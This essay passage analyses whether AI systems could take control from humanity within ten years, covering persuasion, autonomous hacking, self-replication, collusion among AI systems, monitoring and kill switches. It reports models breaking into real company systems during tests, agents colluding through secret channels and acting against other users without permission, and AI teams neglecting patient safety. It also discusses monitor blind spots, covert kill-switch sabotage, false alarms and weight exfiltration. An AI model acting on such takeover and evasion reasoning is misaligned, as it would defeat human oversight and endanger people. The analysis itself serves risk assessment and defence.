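Several experiments have compared AI with human persuaders. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes one from 2025 with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it was talking to, it succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading them were 81% higher than those of a human without that information. In another experiment, with 76,977 people and 19 models, a model's size affected its persuasiveness far less than how developers trained and instructed it.

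*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025. Some participants chatted with one of four AI models about immigration, while others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case. The chats shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points on average and the video by 0.135, about two thirds as much. But a short video is a weak comparison, because the person in it can't answer objections.

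*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with either an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers as well as the debaters, some of whom returned for a second study after about eight hours of coaching. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that AI was also better than people at writing appeals for donations.

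This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It doesn't refute the prediction, because people risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Getting a power-station engineer to betray her employer would be far harder, and she could end the conversation or show it to a colleague.

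An AI might not need any particular engineer, though. If one person in 10,000 would agree to help, an AI that contacted a million people would find a hundred helpers, but the other 999,900 might report it.

### Hiring people

An AI with money can often pay people to help it. In February 2026, a marketplace called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents hire people for tasks, including physical ones. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks. This shows that many people are willing to work for an AI, or at least curious about it, but it doesn't show how much work the agents had to offer.

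So far the agents are mostly intermediaries. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that, in practice, a human user gives the agent a task and the agent passes it on to a worker. The paper argues that an agent could still gain all the physical abilities of the people it hires, including driving and moving objects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions early evidence of abuse on RentAHuman, but calls for longer studies covering other platforms before anyone generalises about how common abuse is. It also warns that a filter that checks one task at a time can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

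Soares claims that an AI could hire people for physical jobs without meeting them. This looks right for errands, but not for running a chip factory.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

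AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier ranges contained a weakness that AISI had planted for models to find, but this one did not, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

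| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The head of AISI said the institute had expected the range to withstand AI for much longer. The result shows that AI can get through a carefully built network on its own, for less than the price of a cheap laptop.

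Three conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse such work. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network during the attack.

The missing safeguards matter least here, because a hostile AI would not refuse to help itself. The lack of defenders matters more, because they might notice an attack. If an attack takes 100 actions and each has a 2% chance of alerting somebody, the attacker would go unnoticed only about 13% of the time. Those odds would protect any one company well, but an AI that attacked a hundred similar companies would still get into about thirteen of them, unless the first alert made the others more watchful.

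Other tests suggest the best models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite.

Limits like these may not last long. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models have improved faster than either estimate predicted.

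### When tests reached real companies

In 2026, several models got into the computers of real companies by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

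Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. OpenAI referred to the exploitation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in a statement on cyber risk. AISI has also published a report on an incident during its own testing.

Simulated networks might be unrealistically easy to break into, but the models in these cases got into real company systems that weren't built for a test. Those systems may still not have been well defended, and nobody has published how often models tried to get into a real system and failed, so the incidents don't show how likely an attempt is to succeed. They also provide little evidence about whether an AI could keep what it had taken, because the models were trying to finish an exercise and had no reason to hide for months or gather resources.

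### Copying itself

An AI that broke into a computer might try to run a copy of itself there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's file, the software that lets it use tools, and suitable chips.

In 2025 AISI tested the parts of this job separately in RepliBench, a set of evaluations that covered obtaining money and compute, getting hold of the model's file, installing it elsewhere, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeded on only 7% of its tries would pass that test about half the time, so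 the scores don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do the whole job reliably.

In experiments from the same 2026 paper, language models broke into a target computer, copied themselves onto it and started the copy. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that spread by itself through an isolated test network, using a language model small enough to run on a single chip. Individual attempts often failed, but many copies could keep trying the difficult machines until one got in.

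A program that can run on one chip can spread more easily, but the single chip limits how clever it can be. A leading model needs a rack of chips, and these racks are far scarcer than ordinary computers. Their owners pay a lot for them and would probably notice if someone else were using one. An escaped AI could try to rent a rack instead, but it would have to earn a steady income to pay for it.

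To escape, the AI would also need access to the file that stores the numbers it consists of. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally cannot read these numbers. An agent can copy them only if it has access to the computer where the file is stored, so a company can do a lot to prevent an escape by guarding that file. A leading model's file would probably take up more than a terabyte, so a company can also make an escape harder by limiting how much data leaves its buildings.

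None of that protection applies to models that anyone can download. An agent running on one doesn't need to steal the model's file, because copies are already on the internet. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. If that gap stays small, downloadable models will match the best scientists soon after the first AI does, early in the ten-year period.

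### Finding flaws and fixing them

The skills that let AI break into software also let it find weak points for people to repair. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, unauthorized access might become harder to gain over the ten years, even as attackers improved.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

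Large companies can keep up with fixing security flaws, at least for now. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year. The small teams and volunteers who maintain a lot of important software are finding it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of publicly listed flaws found by Anthropic's models. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed.

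Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own code before they release it, and once they have fixed a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it again. They also often get the best models first. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) suggests defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills. AI that could write computer-checked proofs in mathematics might also prove that a program is free of whole classes of flaws.

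But a software fix does nothing until somebody installs it. A hospital may put this off because it can't shut down its scanners, and a factory may use a machine whose maker went out of business years ago. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of slow adoption, which here helps the attacker. Better code also can't protect a company from an AI agent that it has given the password to.

Defenders may well gain the advantage in software security in the long run, especially if companies let AI write and install the fixes. Those companies would then depend on AI to keep AI out, which is safe only if the defending AI stays on their side. The most dangerous time is probably the first few years, when AI can find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

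### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The International AI Safety Report is an evidence review written for governments by a large group of experts. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 edition concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, Axios adds, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

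That edition came out in February 2026, before most of the results described here. Mythos Preview got through AISI's smaller network in April. The paper on models that hack and copy themselves followed in May, the companies began to disclose the intrusions in July, and the Zero Energy result came in December. Over the same period the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold.

The later results are most relevant to gaining access to real-world systems, which AI is clearly much better at than it was in February. None of them shows an AI keeping money or computers for long while people tried to take them back, so the report's conclusion may still have been correct in December. But that conclusion covers only systems that do not yet match the best scientists.

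## Whether many AI systems would act together

Most of the money, accounts and computers that AI systems can reach are spread across millions of agents, which different people run for different purposes. If no single system can overpower humanity, whether AI systems could disempower humanity within ten years depends on whether something could make many of them act together.

### Total strength and the balance of power

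A common objection to stories of AI takeover is that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will stop any one system from bringing down civilisation. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new technology. But he argues that if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. It wouldn't help people if half the systems worked for one company and half for its rival. He doesn't expect communication to be a problem, since the systems could open email accounts and write to each other.

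The conclusion follows if AI systems act together, but almost any large group looks dangerous on that assumption. The economist Robin Hanson notes in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that most working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their property. The workers would presumably win, yet nobody worries about it. So AI systems are "collectively" able to disempower humanity, in any useful sense, only if they can form an alliance as well as win with one. Their ability to form one depends partly on motive, because a system can recruit others only if they have some reason to join.

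In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger tentatively guesses that there won't be many different AI systems at his capability threshold before one of them can destroy the world. But he argues that having many would hardly reduce the danger.

One possibility is that a single system can kill everybody by itself. If the other systems don't care whether humans survive, they have no reason to stop it, and they have some reason to help, because people are possible competitors and threats to them too. If no system can do it alone, Bensinger expects that the systems could coordinate, and that they would if they did not value human power for its own sake.

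His first argument leaves out a selfish reason the other systems might have to protect people. A system that had just conquered the world would be a far more dangerous competitor to the other systems than people had been. A country may likewise defend a neighbour it dislikes to keep a stronger enemy off its border. The other systems would have less reason to protect people if the would-be conqueror could make them a promise they trusted.

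Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. They might read each other's code, or predict each other's decisions well enough to know which of them would keep a bargain. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't check what a superintelligence was going to do.

Critics reply that two systems that each want to control the whole future are as much in conflict with each other as with us, so one might just as well side with people against the other. But rivals can gain by cooperating. Suppose each system expects people to switch it off eventually. Both would do better to remove the people and toss a coin for control of the future, because each would then have a 50% chance of getting it instead of none.

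But that bargain works only if the loser accepts the result of the toss. A system that expected to lose a later fight would have reason to prefer human rule.

### Why the systems might check each other

Hanson calls it quite implausible that all advanced AI systems would merge into a single side. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that competition usually limits the harm that powerful parties do. Armies restrain one another, and employees can leave a bad employer for a better one. AI systems may be cleverer than people, he says, but they will have AI competitors, and people will have AI advisers.

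Hanson imagines a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm would quickly notice and replace the scheduler. He accepts that an AI in charge of an army could do a lot of damage before the government cut off its supplies, but he points out that people already live with the risk of coups. They have also lived for centuries alongside firms and governments that are far more intelligent than any individual, and he doesn't think they are much worse off for it.

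Firms and governments, however, are made of people, and employees could try to stop a plan that would hurt everybody, including them. An organisation staffed entirely by AI would lack that safeguard. Hanson also suggests liability insurance for the harm that runaway AI does to outsiders. This might work well for AI-driven taxis but would be useless after a successful takeover.

A better argument, from Hanson, is that those who start a revolution have to worry about being the victims of the next one. He thinks fear of punishment, more than kindness, keeps people from seizing each other's property. If three AI systems rob humanity and divide the proceeds, the weakest of them has helped to show that robbery works and could be robbed next. Hanson still says that any coalition might attempt a revolution if it thought it had a majority of force for the moment.

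Rivalry among AI systems might not protect people. In the nineteenth century, European powers that had fought each other for centuries divided up most of Africa without a major war among themselves. African rulers who relied on that rivalry for protection usually didn't get it. But the European powers already had their own armies and territory, while AI systems would start out working for people, on machines that people own. They would have to form an alliance without their owners noticing.

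Eric Drexler, the engineer who wrote *Nanosystems*, thinks people can make it very difficult for AI systems to collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that nobody needs a single superintelligent system that runs everything. Several AI systems could compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People would choose a plan with advice from other systems, specialised agents would carry out its parts, and others would check the results. Any one checker could expose a plot, even if none was trustworthy by itself.

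According to Drexler, AI systems can collude more easily when they are few, have similar histories and goals, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. To make collusion harder, people can use many different systems, restrict which ones can message each other, and give each only the information its task requires. He thinks developers would often want to do this anyway, because diverse critics catch more mistakes.

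Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that advanced AI systems would *inevitably* collude. It shows that people could prevent collusion, though not that they will. Many companies now find it convenient to run teams of agents that are copies of one model, share files and message each other. These teams meet most of the conditions on Drexler's first list. His designs count against the ten-year claim only to the extent that people adopt them, including those who run armies and data centres.

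A system that rebelled alone and escaped from such an arrangement on a small budget would also have to earn money in competition with stronger systems running on far more chips. Unless it had a rare skill or allies, it might never grow. For comparison, someone with the only copy of GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become rich, but today a business built on it would quickly lose to competitors with better models.

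### A plot among three systems

Suppose three companies each run one advanced AI system, and the three systems, A, B and C, are equally strong. Each has its own goals and values control of all the world's resources at 100, and a smaller share proportionately less. Under human control, each gets 10. If all three attack together without warning, they have a 90% chance of winning, and if they win they will split everything evenly. If they fail, people delete them and they get nothing.

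If A trusts the others and expects no leaks, joining is worth 90% of 33, or about 30, three times the value of staying loyal. But the three would have to plan the attack. If that takes 50 messages, and each message has a 2% chance of exposing them, they have only a 36% chance of staying hidden. And if B and C each have a 20% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that neither does is 64%.

| What A expects | Chance that the plot succeeds | Value to A of joining (staying loyal is worth 10) |
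|---|---|---|
| No leaks, loyal partners, an even split | 90% | 30 |
| The same, but the winners fight and destroy half of what they gained | 90% | 15 |
| Loyal partners and an even split, but 50 messages that might leak | 33% | 11 |
| The same, but each partner might report the plot | 21% | 7 |
| A plot with B alone, with 25 messages, while C helps people | 24% | 12 |

In the last row, A and B have only a 50% chance of winning if nobody finds out, because C is against them. But they need fewer messages, A has only one partner to worry about, and each gets half the world. This makes the smaller plot worth more to A than the larger one, so people can't assume they are safe just because one system would never join.

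The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent systems to find ways to trust each other and divide the gains, which would put them near the first row. Drexler wants people to make leaks and reports so likely that the systems end up in the fourth row.

A's choice also depends on the value of staying loyal. If A expects its company to replace it with a newer model next month, loyalty may be worth almost nothing, and even a plot worth 7 is attractive. People could make plots less attractive by rewarding systems that report them. But A may have reason to join a plot that would probably fail. With a 21% chance of success, the three systems would not be able to disempower humanity in the sense of the ten-year claim. To raise that chance above 85%, they would need completely loyal partners and no more than about a 0.1% chance of a leak for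 each message.

### Copies of the same model

If A, B and C were copies of one model, trust would be much less of a problem, because each could treat its own decision as a good guide to what the others would do. Their 20% chances of reporting would no longer be independent, since all three would tend to join or all three to refuse. If Drexler's checkers are ten different systems, each with an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them does. If they are ten identical copies that see the same evidence, the chance might be hardly more than 20%.

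Millions of people can use copies of the same model, and only a few companies have enough compute to train the leading models. So a billion AI agents might run on only a handful of models that differ much in character. Copies of a model can still have different goals, since each has its own instructions and sees different things. But if training made a model secretly hostile to people, every copy would probably share that hostility.

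Thinking alike can also make it harder for AI systems to work together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, a group needed at least six requests for A and at least two for B. When all nine agents saw the same number, or no number, nothing in their prompts distinguished them. When each agent saw a different number, the overall share of requests for A hardly changed, but agents within a group made more varied choices, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

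A meaningless number was apparently enough to help agents divide up work instead of all crowding into the same tasks. Copies attempting a takeover would also have to divide up work, since some would need to guard servers while others earned money, but this doesn't look hard. Thinking alike would be an advantage when every copy has to do the same thing, such as refusing an order at the same moment.

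### How well do today's agents work together?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a single agent serving all the users. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a full clinic calendar, group bookings and a queue of software changes.

In the computing test, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs than their budget allowed, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without permission about four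 to seven times in each run.

The AI systems' failures to act together were often easy to fix. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the results at every team size. Teams of four or eight did better than the single agent when their leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent serving everyone. These agents were also serving users with competing requests, and agents that share a goal can do much better. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

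Agents with a shared goal can fail in a way that matters more for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model, build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

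With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than with software built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testers could not have predicted how a model would behave on one team task by testing it alone or on another team task.

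The main cause on the hospital task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they noticed that it would harm patients. Differences in testing, noticing and attempting repairs accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the recommender task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. But teams did about as well as a single agent on most tests when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone.

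The agents didn't conspire. They did the jobs they had been given, and the harm came from what none of them did. Similar lapses could ruin an attempted takeover, for example if every agent assumed that another had checked the backup power. But they could also ruin the defence that Hanson and Drexler count on, a balance of power among AI systems. A monitoring agent that sees another system moving money somewhere odd may decide that reporting it isn't its job. The balance can protect people only if some systems act when they notice something wrong, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often don't.

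*Colosseum* (2026) comes closer to testing cooperation against people's wishes. Its agents were supposed to work together on a shared task, but some had a secret channel through which they could form a smaller group with its own aims. Most models tended to collude when they had such a channel, even though nobody had told them to. Often, however, they agreed on a plan in their messages and then chose actions that did not carry it out. To detect this, the experimenters measured how far the agents' actions fell short of the best result for the whole group, instead of relying on their messages.

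Today's models sometimes plot together with little or no prompting, which counts against Drexler's hope if developers leave private channels open. But plotting is much easier in a small test than between rival companies' systems, which would have to find each other, work out whether an offer was a trap, and keep their promises for months. Plans are also not yet much of a threat when the models that make them don't follow them, though better models might follow them more reliably, just as better instructions made the clinic teams more reliable.

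### Could one developer's systems pull ahead?

If one company's AI systems were far enough ahead of everyone else's, they would not need alliances. They could perhaps ignore both rival AI and people, and they would mostly be copies of one another.

Raschka estimates that the best AI models are currently only about three months ahead of the best downloadable one, and Epoch AI estimates a lead of six to seven months in hacking skills. The real lead may be longer, because AI companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The estimates also compare only the models' abilities, not how many copies each side can afford to run.

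A three-month lead matters more when progress is faster. At the pace METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the leader could do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower could. If automating AI research tripled the pace, which is the upper end of what Davidson expects without an explosion, the ratio would be 5.7. At ten times the pace, it would be more than 300, and the follower would be far behind at any given time, even if it went through the same improvements three months later.

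The leading systems would still have to use their advantage before rivals caught up. If they needed two years to build robots and secure a power supply, a rival three months behind would have time to match the abilities they started with, and might help people defend themselves. To prevent this, the leading systems would have to sabotage the rival, take its chips or persuade a government to shut it down. A short lead is therefore decisive only if the leading systems can take over quickly or hold their rivals back. Otherwise, several AI systems would probably have to act together to take over.

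Developers that quickly catch up with the leaders would give people more systems to use as checks on each other, but would also make it harder to keep every system under supervision. Anyone can run a downloadable model without Drexler's checkers and tell it to look for allies.

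## Whether people could be defeated or could stop the systems

Even if AI systems worked together very well, they would still have to defeat people who were trying to stop them. People live almost everywhere, so some would probably survive even a terrible attack. But to stay in charge of the world, people would have to defeat the systems or switch them off in time.

### RAND's study of extinction

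In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer summarised in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They tested this against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

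Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team concluded that even if AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss and judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

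Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But there are much stronger greenhouse gases, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce them on a huge scale without international monitors finding out.

So the team ruled out nuclear war but not the other two. Vermeer's verdict is that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible, and could not happen by accident. An AI would need:

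- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

An AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team thought AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and watch for new diseases, all of which would be worth doing even if AI never became hostile.

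The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already knew about. One reader, unsatisfied, asked for an example of another method. The reader had a point, but a study of three methods can only show that those three would be difficult.

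### How much easier is control?

The ten-year claim is about control, so it requires only some of the items on Vermeer's list. The AI would need some help or secrecy, and enough force to defeat resistance. It would not need a particular objective, and it might not need to be able to keep running without people.

The Observatory's main argument is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 people in the country.

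The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a country will surrender. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, or roughly one person in 1,100, and Britain went on fighting. When the Netherlands surrendered in 1940, the German army was already inside the country, but it never crossed the English Channel to Britain. A conqueror usually needs forces to occupy a country, so an AI would have to find soldiers, police or robots. However, Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later, whereas nobody could rescue humanity, except perhaps other AI systems.

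The Observatory also argues that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any period, so RAND's finding that it would be hard to kill everyone in one attack is not very reassuring. Another reader accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts. The Observatory's argument seems to me a fair criticism of RAND's study, which did not consider an AI that took over first and killed people later. But it can't support the ten-year claim, because it assumes that the AI has control, which is the point at issue. The Observatory suggests that an AI might gain control by manipulating the media, breaking into banks and hiring people, but it admits that this is speculative.

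Weapons that could not kill everyone might still help an AI take over. According to the Observatory, RAND's full report considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and judged two of them serious risks, one of which was deceiving the people authorized to launch the weapons. An AI might also threaten to use nuclear weapons itself. Such threats have been much better at protecting governments from attack than at making other governments hand over power, so they would probably be most useful for defending the kind of headquarters that Karnofsky describes. An AI that still needed the power grid would also have good reason not to carry out the threat.

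### Stopping one company's systems

A company can stop its own systems faster than anyone else. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room works. A second AI monitors the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If the job has to stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them on every request. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers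 with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

This last feature is sensible when AI writes so much of the companies' code. An AI that crudely sabotaged Control Room would stop itself. To avoid that, it would have to change the system while leaving it apparently working, which is harder.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The company says it has separate ways to shut down the services its customers use.

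The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network, so half an hour is quick enough if the alarm comes early. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company overhauled its response after studying that attack, and it might not catch a different one as early.

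Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show that some attacks by an AI might go undetected. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. Its monitors caught 8 of them every time and 12 some of the time, and never caught the other 20. An AI that knew which attacks the monitors always missed would use those. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

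Companies will sometimes stop their own work. TechSpot reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But customers could still use the models it had already released, and stopping those would cost the company much more.

Salesforce's MuleSoft also sells businesses an off switch for their AI agents. It blocks the credentials an agent needs, and can halt anything from a single request to a company's whole account. It should work well against an agent that relies on the credentials it was given, but would be little use against one that had stolen others. Neither MuleSoft's switch nor OpenAI's can stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

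### Stopping a country's data centres

A government could cut the power to the data centres that run leading models, which are hard to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a city. If El Louadi is roughly right about how few companies control most compute, a head of government could phone all their chief executives in an afternoon. If an AI had locked a company's staff out, the grid operator could disconnect the building, and its diesel generators would run out of fuel after a day or so. The AI could copy files elsewhere in that time, so somebody would have to cut the data cables too.

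The difficulty in stopping the AI systems is deciding to do it, because a halt could be expensive. The US economy produces roughly $600 billion of goods and services a week. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the country, output was about 9% lower than at the end of 2019. If a halt to AI reduced output by the same share, it would cost about $54 billion a week. A halt today would probably cost far less, because most work still doesn't depend on AI, but it could cost far more after several years with AI better than the best scientists.

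During the pandemic, governments kept hospitals, power stations and food shops open. They would want to exempt the same services from a halt to AI. But if AI ran those services, the exemptions would leave it in control of the services people need most. Without the exemptions, some patients would die, and the warning that prompted the halt might be false.

The cost of a halt also makes later halts less likely. A government that had spent $54 billion on a false alarm would want better evidence before ordering another halt, and an AI that understood this might deliberately set off a few false alarms to make a later shutdown less likely. A warning that would lead to a shutdown in the first year after AI matched the best scientists might therefore lead only to an inquiry in the eighth.

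Preparation would make halting AI systems less disruptive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries competing in AI should make resilience a core part of their strategy. For instance, a hospital's ability to run on paper records for a week would be useful even if nothing worse than a software failure ever happened. Such preparation would also make a government more willing to act on an uncertain warning.

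### Stopping AI everywhere

Rival governments would have to act together to stop AI worldwide, and each would worry that the others had secretly kept some of it running. They would also have to agree on what had happened. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. If officials blamed a foreign government by mistake, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed to shut the agents down.

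In another exercise, based on AI 2027, the players did shut everything down and still lost. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes how AI experts and former officials met in Washington and faced an AI that had gone "conspicuously rogue". They had servers unplugged all over the world, but this took a few months. By then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also switched off all the AI systems that might have helped them find it.

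The ending of this game shows what the players believed about superintelligence, not what a superintelligent system could do. Today's leading models need too much specialised hardware to hide like that, though future systems may not. The delay is more believable because governments seldom agree on anything important within days.

Governments could prepare for a global shutdown by building the controls into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be much harder to circumvent, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar idea, in which regulators could switch a chip off remotely and the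 chip might disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The scientists chose chips because few companies make them.

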